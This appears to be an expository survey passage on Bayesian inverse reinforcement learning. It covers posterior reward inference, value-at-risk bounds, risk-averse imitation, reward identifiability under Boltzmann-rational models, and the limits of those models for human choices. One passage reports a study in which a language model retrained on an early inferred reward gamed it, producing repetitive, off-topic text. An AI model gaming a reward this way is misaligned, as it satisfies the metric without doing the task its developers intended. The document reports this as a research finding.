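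The average reward also did worse than the most probable reward in their grid experiments, even with the Gaussian prior that had generated the rewards. On the smallest problem its policies lost 2.21, against 0.16 for the most probable reward, although the gaps on three larger problems were only about 0.1. If the prior, the behavioural model and the sampling were all correct, this could happen only by chance, so the results are evidence of an error in one of them rather than in the theorem.

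### Limits on the loss

The average reward gives no idea of how badly the chosen policy might do. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the whole posterior to put a limit on the loss of any policy:

1. Draw a large number of reward functions from the posterior.
2. For each one, subtract the value of the chosen policy from the value of the best policy.
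3. Sort these losses and find the one at a chosen percentile, such as the 95th. This is the value at risk, a measure that Brown and Niekum borrow from finance.
4. Move a few places up the list to allow for the limited number of samples. With 1,000 samples, the 961st smallest loss is a 95 per cent confidence bound on the 95th percentile.

Because the units of the reward are arbitrary, they require the absolute values of the reward weights to add up to 1.

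They tested the bound on 200 random nine-by-nine grids, with a policy from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The bound exceeded the true loss by an average of 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. It was at least as large as the true loss in 98 per cent of trials. Syed and Schapire's 2008 bound exceeded the true loss by 142.59 after one demonstration, and would need 23,146 demonstrations to do as well as the new bound did with one.

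This comparison makes the new bound look better than it is. Each square had one feature, so the rewards of two squares could differ by at most 1, and with γ = 0.9 no policy could lose more than 10. A bound of over 140 is therefore useless on such a grid and easy to improve on. But 0.94 out of a possible 10 is still informative after a single demonstration. The older bound has the advantage of needing no model of the demonstrator's mistakes, because it compares the policy with what she did.

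In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum ranked three policies after one demonstration of 100 steps, in which the car changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. They compared their bound with the worst possible loss given the difference in feature averages:

| Policy | Collisions | Value-at-risk bound | Feature-average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
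| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, aims at other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The feature-average bound ranks the safe policy last because that policy uses the lanes differently from the demonstrator, and a car spends far more time in lanes than in collisions. The value-at-risk bound ranks all three policies correctly. Brown and Niekum did not test whether a single inferred reward would also have ranked them correctly, so the experiment is better evidence against feature averages than for the posterior.

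### How the bound depends on the behavioural model

The driver's 20 trips give different bounds on an agent's loss under the two posteriors. Suppose the agent always takes route 3. Its loss is 1 if d = −1 and 0 if d is 0 or +1. The optimal-value posterior gives d = −1 a probability of 0.08, which is more than 5 per cent, so the 95 per cent bound on the loss is 1. The soft-value posterior gives it a probability of 0.001, so the bound is 0.

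Both figures are correct given their assumptions, and drawing more samples would not bring them closer together. The allowance in the fourth step covers only sampling error, not the chance that the driver makes mistakes in some other way. The choice of percentile also matters, since a 90 per cent bound would be 0 under both models.

Brown and Niekum saw a similar effect when they varied β. Their demonstrator took the best action 80 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise, however bad the mistake. With β between 1 and 10, the bound was rarely below the true loss, even though this demonstrator was not Boltzmann-rational. With β = 50, the learner treated the demonstrator's mistakes as preferences, and the bound was often too low. Brown and Niekum leave the question of how to choose β for a given demonstrator to future work.

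### Risk-averse policies

An agent can also use the posterior to choose a safer policy. Minimising the value at risk directly is computationally hard, and this measure ignores how bad the losses beyond the percentile are. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead, which is the average result over the worst cases, such as the worst 5 per cent. Their agent maximises

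$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(\pi,R)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}\big[\psi(\pi,R)\big],$$

where ψ measures how well policy π does under reward R. With λ = 1 and total reward as the measure, the agent follows the best policy for the average reward, as in Ramachandran and Amir's theorem. With λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. For each sampled reward, the total is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, so linear programming can find the best policy. With thousands of states this takes a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

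The choice of ψ matters because it can make an agent's caution depend on an arbitrary choice between two descriptions of the same preferences. Suppose ψ is the total reward, λ is 0, and the agent uses the optimal-value posterior from the 20 trips. If we set the shared road's reward to 0 and route 3's to d, route 3 gives −1 in the worst 5 per cent of cases, so the agent takes the shared road. If we instead set route 3's reward to 0 and the shared road's to −d, the driver's preferences are the same, but the agent takes route 3.

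Brown and colleagues' second measure avoids this problem by subtracting the demonstrator's total from the agent's. If the agent takes route 3 with probability q, the difference is (q − ½)d under either description. In the worst 5 per cent of cases, the agent falls further behind the driver the further q is from ½, so it copies her and takes route 3 half the time. With the soft-value posterior, giving the average a weight of only 5 per cent is enough to make the agent take route 3 every time.

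An agent with a posterior over rewards can be cautious and still improve on its demonstrator. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that the agent hedges by imitating the demonstrator where the posterior leaves the reward uncertain, and departs from her behavior where the posterior makes it highly probable that some states are good or bad.

In one experiment, Brown and colleagues gave the agent a single demonstration on a grid of white and red squares. The demonstrator kept to the white squares, which shows that red is worse but not by how much. With λ = 1, the agent took a shortcut through red from states the demonstrator had not visited. With the second measure and a low λ, it went around the red squares. The 2008 maximum entropy method produced a very random policy that sometimes moved away from the exit, and it did worse on average and in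 the worst cases. However, Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the posterior that their own method had optimised, which gave their method an obvious advantage.

With λ = 0 and total reward as the measure, their agent also departed from the demonstration in one state, the behaviour Choi and Kim objected to in a different method. They attribute this to β = 10, which allows for occasional mistakes, and report that the agent matches every demonstrated action when β is large.

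Bajgar and colleagues tested risk-averse policies against known true rewards on their 100 random grids. They compared the best policy for the average reward with the best policy for the worst 10 per cent of the posterior. The scale is the same as before, with 100 for the best policy under the true reward. The last two columns can exceed 100 because some rewards in the posterior are more generous than the true one:

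| Posterior and policy | True reward | Average over the posterior | Worst 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average reward | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, risk-averse | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average reward | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, risk-averse | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |

Caution helped little here. With samples from ValueWalk, it improved the worst cases by 2.2 points but lowered the average score by 4.4. With QVIRL's faster approximation, it improved the worst cases by 0.7 points and lowered the average by 16.8, probably because QVIRL approximates the extremes of the posterior less well than the middle. The best policy for the true reward scored −4.1 in the worst cases, because it crosses states whose rewards the demonstrations left uncertain.

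### Choosing which demonstration to request

Ramachandran and Amir's theorem applies to an agent that learns nothing more about the reward before it acts. If the agent can ask for another demonstration, it needs to know where its uncertainty about the reward could lead it to act badly, and the average reward does not show this.

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the value at risk for each starting state. The agent asks what the demonstrator would do in the state with the highest value at risk, updates the posterior and repeats. It stops when no state's value at risk is above a chosen threshold, such as 5 per cent of the best achievable total reward.

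In an earlier method, the agent instead asks about the states where it is least sure which action is best. In an example from the same paper, the agent could not avoid a blue feature from any state on the right of a grid, so more questions about those states would have helped little. The agent using the earlier method still asked its second question about one of them, while the risk-aware agent asked about a state next to a yellow feature.

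How much this helps depends on the task. In one set of grids, where few starting states were informative, an agent that asked at random needed 3.45 times more demonstrations to bring its worst loss below 0.01. In other grids, almost any question was informative and the advantage was small. Another method, ARC, learned more from each question by estimating the expected information gain, but took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-aware method.

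The researchers also applied the method to a robot that learns where to put a vase or a spoon on a crowded table. The robot considers 50 random arrangements of the other objects and requests a demonstration for the one where its placement could be furthest from what the person wants. In 100 simulated trials, its errors were smaller than with random requests. Its estimated upper bound on the error stayed above the actual worst error and tightened with each demonstration.

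Bajgar and colleagues made this kind of questioning possible on larger problems. On the random grids, QVIRL learned almost as much from up to 30 requests as the much slower ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten. In the spacecraft simulator, the agent started with one demonstration and chose where each further ten-step demonstration should begin. Choosing by value at risk or by expected information about the reward worked substantially better than choosing at random.

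Well-chosen requests can also reduce ambiguity that more ordinary trips would leave. For example, the driver's ordinary trips cannot separate the rewards of the two stretches of route 3. If the agent asks her to start from a side road where she can join the route halfway, her choice depends on the second stretch alone. However, no request can distinguish two rewards that differ only by potential shaping.

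The behavioural model also affects when the agent stops asking. Suppose the agent plans to take route 3 and will stop once its 95 per cent bound is at most 0.5. After 20 trips, the bound is 1 with the optimal-value model, so the agent asks for more trips, but 0 with the soft-value model, so it stops.

### Inferring the objective of a language model

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply posterior reward inference to language models. They trained models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' output. For each prompt, they collected one continuation from the trained model (o⁺) and one from the original model (o⁻).

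The learner describes each text by a list of features φ, which it takes from the language model's internal representation, and assumes that the reward is θ·φ. It starts with a Gaussian prior on θ and uses the likelihood

$$P(o^+\text{ preferred to }o^-\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\alpha\,\theta^{\top}(\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-))\big)}.$$

This is the Boltzmann rule for one choice between two options, with α in place of β. Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next, and the posterior narrowed with every round.

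They then trained the original model again, using the posterior's average reward in place of the classifier's score. With the average from the first round, the model learned to earn reward without doing the task properly, writing repetitive fragments and drifting off topic. With the averages from later rounds, its text was fluent and its toxicity fell about as much as it had with the classifier's score. Each run used a single reward, in line with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem. The posterior's width was useful because it showed that the first average was not ready to train on, though a user would still have to decide how narrow the posterior needs to be.

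Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. They conclude that the method reliably flags texts whose inferred reward is untrustworthy. But most of this correlation follows from the model they chose. When the reward is a weighted sum of features and the weights have independent Gaussian distributions, the variance is a weighted sum of the squared features. It is therefore larger for texts further from the average, whether or not the inferred reward is accurate for them.

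The narrowing is also weaker evidence than it appears. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior in five rounds as in a single pass through all the data, so splitting the data cannot reduce ambiguity by itself. A posterior can also narrow around a wrong answer. The two learners who watched the driver both became more confident with more trips, even though they disagreed.

The toxicity test is more convincing because it does not depend on the posterior's estimate of its own accuracy. The researchers could run it only because they already knew the true reward, which an auditor of someone else's model would not know. On a second task, with a reward for helpfulness, the inferred reward favoured the trained model's text in about 73 per cent of pairs.

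The likelihood also treats each pair as a choice by the trained model in favor of its own text, although the model never compared the two. The inferred reward therefore reflects whatever distinguishes the two models' writing, including side effects of the training.

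## If the demonstrator really is Boltzmann-rational, how much of the reward can be recovered?

The two learners who watched the driver reached different conclusions because they assumed different models of her mistakes, and at most one of those models is right. If a learner has the right model, knows β and the transition probabilities, and can watch for as long as it likes, it can find the demonstrator's policy by counting how often she takes each action in each state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) separates this counting from the harder step of inferring a reward from a known policy. On the driver's map, the learner would know for certain that she takes each road with probability ½ at both forks.

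### What mistakes reveal

In either Boltzmann model, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values:

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}.$$

Suppose another driver reaches a junction and turns left on 90 per cent of trips, goes straight on 9 per cent and turns right on 1 per cent. With β = 1, going straight is worth 2.3 less to her than turning left, and turning right is worth 4.5 less. If she were optimal, she would turn left every time, and we could not tell how much less she valued the other two roads or which of them she preferred.

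Mistakes also help rule out the all-zero reward, which fits any behaviour if the demonstrator is optimal. In the optimal-value model, a demonstrator with no preferences takes every action equally often, so any uneven split rules out the zero reward. The same holds in the soft-value model if every state has the same number of actions and the process never ends. Our driver's map does not meet these conditions, and an indifferent driver in the soft-value model takes route 3 on one trip in three. Our driver's even split at the first fork rules out the zero reward in that model, but matches how an indifferent driver would behave in the optimal-value model.

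This works only because worse mistakes are rarer. If a driver picks a road at random on one trip in ten, no matter how bad the road is, her choices show which road she likes best but nothing more about the others. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, similarly find that when people compare pairs of trajectories, comparisons with Boltzmann errors narrow down the reward further than error-free comparisons, which show only the order of preference. They warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors.

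Both Boltzmann models also give every action some probability, so with enough trips the driver will turn off to the village, where an optimal driver might never go. The learner will then see what she does there. Skalse and colleagues show that only the places she cannot reach stay unknown.

### The rewards behind a soft-value policy

In the soft-value model, the logarithm of an action's probability is β times the difference between the action's soft value and the state's soft value. Writing out the action's value as its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and then solving for the reward, gives

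$$r(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

The only unknown on the right-hand side is v, the demonstrator's soft value function. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy contains no information about v. Any function of states can be used as v, and each one gives a different reward function that produces exactly the observed policy.

To see why, choose any v and use the formula to define r. If the next state is worth v(s'), the value of an action is (1/β) ln π(a|s) + v(s). The softened maximum of these values is

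$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_a \exp\big(\ln\pi(a\mid s)+\beta v(s)\big)=v(s)+\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=v(s),$$

because the probabilities add up to one. So v satisfies the soft Bellman equations for this reward.

It remains to show that no other function does. Cao and colleagues look at the gap between the true value function and v. The smallest gap must be at least γ times a weighted average of the gaps in the states that follow, and so at least γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the smallest gap cannot be negative. The same reasoning shows that the largest gap cannot be positive, so the gap is zero everywhere.

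Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 40 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. The missing 10 are the values of v, one for each state.

### The rewards behind an optimal-value policy

The optimal-value model needs one more step. Here the logarithm of an action's probability is βQ* minus a quantity that is the same for every action in the state. We can find that quantity because the most frequent action is the best one, and its Q* is the value of the state. Subtracting the largest log probability in the state therefore tells us how much worse each action is than the best:

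$$r(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln\pi(a\mid s)-\max_{a'}\ln\pi(a'\mid s)\Big)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

Again, v can be any function of states. Skalse and Abate use the same fact in their proof, that the smallest shortfall from the best action in each state is zero.

For our driver, write v₁ for the value of the first fork and v₂ for the value of the second. The destination has a value of 0, since nothing happens after it. With β and γ both equal to 1, the two formulas give:

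| | Soft-value model | Optimal-value model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared road | v₁ − v₂ − 0.69 | v₁ − v₂ |
| Route 1 or 2, from the second fork | v₂ − 0.69 | v₂ |
| Route 1 or 2, whole trip | v₁ − 1.39 | v₁ |
| Route 3 | v₁ − 0.69 | v₁ |
| Preference for route 3 | 0.69 | 0 |

The unknown v₂ cancels over a whole trip, and v₁ adds the same amount to every route. So the learner can determine how the routes compare, but not which stretch of road she likes. In the soft-value model she prefers route 3 by ln 2, and in the optimal-value model she values all three routes equally.

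That disagreement arises because, for the same v, the soft-value reward is lower by −(1/β) ln p, where p is the largest action probability in the state. This reduction applies to every choice and is larger where the demonstrator is less predictable. In our driver's case it is 0.69 at each fork, so it applies twice on routes 1 and 2 but only once on route 3. The extra reduction offsets the value that the soft-value model gives to having a second choice.

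### How much stays ambiguous

The terms containing v are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the possible next states. If reward can also depend on the next state, the formulas give only the average reward for each action, and next-state redistribution can change the individual rewards without changing that average. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards produce the same policy in the soft-value model exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and next-state redistribution, and that the same is true of the optimal-value model. The two models therefore leave equally large but different sets of possible rewards, and for our driver the sets have no reward in common.

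Both transformations change the expected total of every policy by the same amount, so a learner with the right model can rank all policies, not only identify the best one. If our driver follows the soft-value model, taking route 3 on 80 per cent of trips is better for her than taking it on 60 per cent, whereas if she follows the optimal-value model, all policies are equally good.

An optimal demonstrator reveals much less. The rewards that fit her behaviour are

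$$r(s,a)=v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\mid s,a\big]-g(s,a),$$

where g is zero for the optimal actions and can be any positive number for the others. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's mistakes determine every one of these numbers.

Skalse and Abate use a counting argument to show that optimal behaviour cannot generally reveal the full ranking of policies. At each of the two forks, the optimal choice can be one road, the other, or either, so a learner watching an optimal driver can distinguish only nine cases, but there are infinitely many ways to rank the policies. The exceptions are problems with one state and two actions, and special cases such as a demonstrator for whom every action is optimal.

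Even this assumes that she takes each optimal action at least some of the time. If two roads are equally good and she always takes the same one out of habit, the learner cannot tell that the other is just as good.

### Using the reward in a new environment

Cao and colleagues connect this problem to an argument the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Patterns in people's past decisions may not hold after a policy changes, because people adapt to the new rules. To predict what they will do next, we need to know what they are trying to achieve.

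Suppose the council builds a bypass that takes the shared road straight to the destination. The learner's reward for the shared road still contains −v₂, but no last stretch adds v₂ back, so the bypass's reward differs from route 3's by −v₂. The learner could have chosen v₂ = 3, which makes the bypass look bad, or v₂ = −3, which makes it look good, because both values fit the old trips perfectly.

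Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. To calculate it, they remove any difference due to shaping or redistribution, rescale both rewards to the same length and take half the distance between them. With the right Boltzmann model, all the rewards that fit are at distance 0 from each other in the original environment. But after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, we can find two of them whose distance is as close to 1 as we like.

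The level crossing shows how this can happen. It was shut on one trip in five, and the driver's average reward there was −2. Suppose she gets −802 when it is shut and 198 when it is open. The average is still −2, so her behaviour would be the same. If the crossing were then shut on 19 per cent of trips instead of 20, the average would rise to +8.

These are implausible preferences about a level crossing, and the result depends on allowing them. The average changes by 0.01 times the difference between the two rewards. If this difference were at most 20, the average could not change by more than 0.2. The theorem covers the worst case over all possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the analysis to likely ones.

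Their own illustration uses less extreme numbers but a larger change in the environment. An agent moves on a slippery grid, where stepping right takes it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each result, and another might give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1. On a dry grid, where the agent always moves straight, the first function rewards stepping right and the second penalizes it.

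A small change in the discount factor can do as much damage, because shaping cancels only at the original value. If shaping adds 950 for entering a state and subtracts 1,000 on the next step, these cancel at γ = 0.95, but at γ = 0.94 each visit gives a net bonus of 10.

### Watching the demonstrator in more than one setting

A second setting can supply the missing information. Suppose another driver has the same reward function as the first but counts each later step at half its value, and both follow the soft-value model. This impatient driver takes the shared road 21 per cent of the time if the last stretch of routes 1 and 2 is worth 2, because much of the reward on those routes then comes late, and 66 per cent of the time if it is worth −2. The patient driver takes it half the time in both cases. Observing both drivers therefore determines v₂ and, with it, the reward for using the bypass.

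Cao and colleagues prove a general version. They set the reward formulas for the two settings equal. With 10 states and 5 actions, this gives 50 equations for 20 unknown values. If the discount factors or transition probabilities differ in a way that makes these equations independent enough, the reward is fixed up to a constant.

They tested this on a random problem of that size. Starting from six different initial guesses, they searched for a reward that would reproduce the exact policy for γ = 0.95. Every search matched the policy closely, but none found the true reward. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, all six searches came close to the true reward apart from a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

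The two discount factors in that test were far apart. Similar ones would also work in theory, but small errors in the data would then cause large errors in the inferred reward. If our impatient driver's discount factor were 0.99 instead of ½, an error of 0.05 in her log-odds would shift the inferred value of the last stretch by 5. The learner would also need to know both discount factors, which nobody can observe directly. Watching the same driver before and after roadworks seems more practical.

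For optimal demonstrators, Amin and Singh needed an experimenter to choose the environments, and they recovered the reward only up to scale and a constant. Cao and colleagues usually need just two settings, because how often a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each action shows how strongly it prefers that action. However, they assume that reward depends only on the state and action. If it also depends on the next state, the learner may need more settings to separate the rewards that are averaged together for each state and action.

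A deadline can provide the same information as a second setting. On the last step, the demonstrator has no future to consider, so her choices show the differences between immediate rewards. Her earlier choices then show how she values the states they lead to. Cao and colleagues prove that these choices can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time and any final payment is known. The demonstrator must also be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, by sufficiently varied paths. A knight on a chessboard does not meet this condition, because every move takes it to a square of the other colour. We could add 1 to the reward of every white square and subtract 1/γ from every black one without affecting any of its choices.

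Another way to remove the ambiguity is to assume more about the reward. If it can depend only on where our driver is, not on which road she takes, then the only explanation of her behaviour in the soft-value model is that being at the second fork gives her a reward of −0.69. Her trips could have refuted this assumption, but they cannot confirm it. For instance, a preference for route 1 over route 2 would have refuted it, since both lead from the same place to the same place.

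The learner can also ask the person to compare pieces of trajectories. Skalse and colleagues consider comparisons between pieces of any length, including an empty one, where the person makes Boltzmann errors with a known β. Her answers would determine the reward of every possible step. For example, the learner could ask our driver whether she would rather drive the shared road and stop at the fork or not set out at all. The learner cannot infer this preference from ordinary trips. Gleave and Toyer note that answering such questions takes more mental effort than demonstrating the task.

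### One action with a known reward

It is also enough to know the reward of one action in each state. If action a₀ has the known reward k(s), the soft-value formula becomes

$$v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\mid s,a_0\big]=k(s)-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\pi(a_0\mid s).$$

There is one linear equation and one unknown for each state, and when γ is below 1 the equations always have exactly one solution. Once the learner has v, it can compute every other reward.

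Suppose a driver could give up at the second fork, and we know that doing so ends the trip with a reward of 0. If she gives up 10 per cent of the time and takes routes 1 and 2 each 45 per cent of the time, then v₂ is ln 10, or 2.3. The last stretch of each route is then worth 2.3 + ln 0.45, or 1.5.

Economists call the same problem dynamic discrete choice. They observe the choices that people or firms make over time and infer what those people or firms gain from options such as replacing a machine or entering a market. In the standard model, each option also has a hidden payoff that the decision-maker sees and the economist does not. If the hidden payoffs are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with a mean of zero, the choices follow the soft-value model exactly. An apparent mistake is then a good decision made for reasons the observer cannot see. The hidden payoffs also explain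 why the soft-value model assigns the driver extra value for having a second choice, because she may have a reason to prefer one of the roads by the time she reaches the fork.

Skalse and colleagues note that economists have extensively studied when such choices determine the payoffs, and describe their own setting as simpler because the learner knows the environment. Economists often set the payoff of one option, such as staying out of the market, to zero in every state. If the true payoff varies from state to state, this assumption gives the wrong v. The fitted reward still reproduces the observed choices, but it can fail in a new environment for the same reason as the bypass reward.

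### Strong preferences or careful choices

So far we have assumed that the learner knows β. If it doesn't, it can recover only the product of β and the reward, because in both formulas doubling β and halving v halves every reward and leaves the policy unchanged.

A wrong β does not matter much for an agent that serves one person. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner is wrong only about β, it learns the true reward multiplied by a positive number, apart from the usual ambiguity, so the ranking of policies is unaffected.

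The scale of the reward matters when the agent has to weigh it against another reward. Suppose two people share a car and choose between two routes. She takes the motorway on 80 per cent of the trips she drives, and he takes the coast road on 70 per cent of his. If both have β = 1, her reward is 1.39 higher for the motorway and his is 0.85 higher for the coast road, so an agent that adds up their rewards takes the motorway. If his β is ½, because he pays less attention to the road signs, the same trips imply a difference of 1.69 in his reward, and the agent should take the coast road.

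### What the prior still decides

A Bayesian learner does not have to pick one v. As Gleave and Toyer put it, the posterior gives some probability to every reward compatible with the demonstrations, provided the prior did. More trips concentrate the posterior on the set of rewards that fit, but the rewards within that set keep the relative probabilities they had under the prior, as with the two stretches of route 3.

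Suppose the learner uses the soft-value model and gives each of the four stretches of road an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero. After unlimited trips, the posterior is still Gaussian, spread over all the values of v₁ and v₂. Its mean is the reward function with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the data: −0.28 for the shared road, 0.28 for route 3 and −0.14 for the last stretch of each other route. These values give the correct preference of 0.69 for route 3, but the prior alone determines how the learner divides that preference among the stretches.

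Skalse and Abate use the smallest reward in each set for a different purpose, as a standard form for comparing two rewards fairly. It is convenient for this, but being small does not make a reward more likely to be what the driver wants.

The prior starts to matter when the bypass opens. The posterior probability that the driver would prefer the bypass to route 3 is 19 per cent with a prior standard deviation of 1 for each stretch, and 47 per cent with a standard deviation of 10. Another thousand trips on the old roads would not change either figure. Unlike a single reward estimate, the posterior shows that the driver's preference is uncertain, but the degree of uncertainty also depends on the prior.

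### Reporting every reward that fits

Some researchers avoid choosing a prior by reporting the whole set of rewards that fit, often called the feasible set. Skalse and colleagues take this approach from econometricians such as Charles Manski. They describe what the data and the existing assumptions allow, instead of adding assumptions until only one answer is left. A learner can rely on any conclusion that holds for every reward in the set.

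If the demonstrator is optimal, few useful conclusions hold for every reward function consistent with its behavior, and planning in a new environment usually requires some way to choose among those functions.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proposes planning with the centroid, the average of all the rewards in a bounded part of the set. Suppose an optimal driver chooses directly between three routes and always takes route 3. If each route is worth between 0 and 1, the centroid gives route 3 a reward of 0.75 and the others 0.375 each. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over that range would compute the same average if it assumed the demonstrator never makes mistakes. By Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, planning with this average minimises the expected loss if that prior is right. The centroid is therefore a reasonable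 choice, but it still depends on a prior, in the form of the bounds.

Choosing the sparsest reward, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* suggests, can still leave a tie. For our driver, two equally sparse rewards fit the soft-value model. One gives her 0.69 for taking route 3, the other gives her −0.69 for taking the shared road, and both give 0 for everything else. They imply the same probability for every trip she could make on this map, but if staying at home is worth 0, only the first gives her a reason to go out.

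## Do people make mistakes the way the Boltzmann model says?

The learner infers our driver's preferences from her mistakes, so it matters whether real people make mistakes the way the Boltzmann model describes. The model makes several assumptions about people, and ordinary driving can violate each of them.

### What the model claims

According to the Boltzmann model, how often a person makes a mistake depends only on how much reward she loses by it. Suppose a driver's motorway exit has almost the same name as another, and a third exit leads to a quarry. Taking the similarly named exit delays her by 20 minutes, and taking the quarry exit delays her by five. The model predicts that she will take the quarry exit more often than the similarly named one. In practice, she will probably confuse the two names now and then and never take the quarry exit.

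In the Boltzmann model, mistakes become exponentially rarer as the loss of reward grows. With β = 1, a person should make a mistake that lowers her reward by 10 only about once in 22,000 choices. Lapses of attention need not follow this pattern. A driver absorbed in a radio play might miss her exit one time in 100, whether the next exit is two miles further on or 20. In both cases the learner would infer that missing the exit lowers her reward by 4.6.

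β is the same in every state, although the same driver may be careful at a busy junction and careless on an empty road. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces it with a function of the state, β(s). This is more realistic, but the learner then has to separate carelessness from weak preferences at every junction.

In the Boltzmann model, mistakes at different steps are independent, so once we know the driver's state, her earlier choices don't help us predict her next one. Suppose a new road would raise the reward of her commute by 1, but she keeps to the old road out of habit. With β = 1, the model gives her a 27 per cent chance of taking the old road each day, so the chance that she takes it on all five days of a working week is about one in 700, yet many people keep to a worse road out of habit for years.

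The model also assumes that she knows the transition probabilities and sees the same options as the learner. Suppose the learner's map includes a short cut through an industrial estate, and she has never heard of the short cut. Since she never takes it, the learner infers that she dislikes it. She may also still avoid a bridge a month after it reopened because she thinks it is shut.

The model also assumes that people value an option by its expected total reward, discounted exponentially. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, and other work showing that they are often sensitive to risk. Hyperbolic discounting can explain why a driver plans on Sunday to leave at six the next morning to avoid the traffic, but at six prefers to sleep. An exponential discounter would not change her mind just because the moment had come closer. A driver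 who is sensitive to risk may choose a toll road that never jams, even if it is slower on average.

A defender of the Boltzmann rule can reply that no simple model gets all of this right, and that the rule only has to be close enough. The economists' interpretation supports this reply, because apparent carelessness may be a response to a payoff the observer cannot see. However, that interpretation requires the hidden payoffs of different options to be independent, which is implausible when two options are nearly the same.

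### Red buses and blue buses

The Boltzmann rule has its roots in the work of the psychologist Duncan Luce, whose choice axiom of 1959 implies that a person chooses option o with probability

$$P(o)=\frac{v(o)}{\sum_{o'}v(o')},$$

where v(o) is a positive number measuring how desirable the option is. As Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) explain in *LESS is More*, making v the exponential of the reward turns this into the Boltzmann rule.

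In Luce's formula, the ratio of two options' probabilities is v(o)/v(o'), whatever other options are available. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the formula, someone who orders tea twice as often as coffee will still do so after the café adds orange juice to the menu.

That seems reasonable for orange juice, but it fails for duplicates, a problem that the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. In the usual example, a commuter likes driving and taking the red bus equally, so she does each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. She doesn't care about the colour, so she should still drive half the time, but the rule now gives driving, the red bus and the blue bus a probability of ⅓ each.

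Routes on a road map are full of near-duplicates, and the two Boltzmann models handle them differently. Suppose our driver values every available route equally. The models then give these probabilities of taking route 3, or a copy of it if there is one:

| The map | Soft-value model | Optimal-value model |
|---|---|---|
| The shared road forks into routes 1 and 2 | ⅓ | ½ |
| The shared road forks into nine nearly identical lanes | 1/10 | ½ |
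| The first fork also offers a copy of route 3 | ½ | ⅔ |
| All three routes leave from a single junction | ⅓ | ⅓ |

The soft-value model in effect counts whole routes, so each extra lane at the end of the shared road makes that road more attractive, even if nobody would notice the difference between the lanes. When outcomes are certain, independence from irrelevant alternatives holds between any two complete routes, so this model has the full duplicates problem.

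The optimal-value model counts only the exits at each junction. Adding lanes beyond the second fork doesn't affect the first choice, but adding a copy of route 3 at the first fork does. Equally good routes therefore get different probabilities depending on where they branch off. Drawing two forks a few metres apart as one roundabout would change the prediction. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the prediction also depends on the direction of travel. If all three routes reach the destination by separate roads, an indifferent driver in this model takes route 3 on half of her outward trips but a third of her return trips.

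Ziebart and colleagues call this label bias, a term from research on labelling sequences such as the words of a sentence. The model divides probability only among the alternatives at each junction, so a route with few forks has an advantage. The most probable route may be the worst one. If routes 1 and 2 are each worth 0.5 more than route 3, then with β = 1 the driver takes the road shared by routes 1 and 2 on 62 per cent of trips and splits those trips evenly between them, so routes 1 and 2 get 31 per cent each and route 3 gets 38 per cent.

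If routes 1 and 2 are so alike that an indifferent driver treats them as one, the optimal-value model correctly predicts an even split at the first fork. But it would predict the same split if the two routes ran through different towns, so its prediction is correct only by coincidence.

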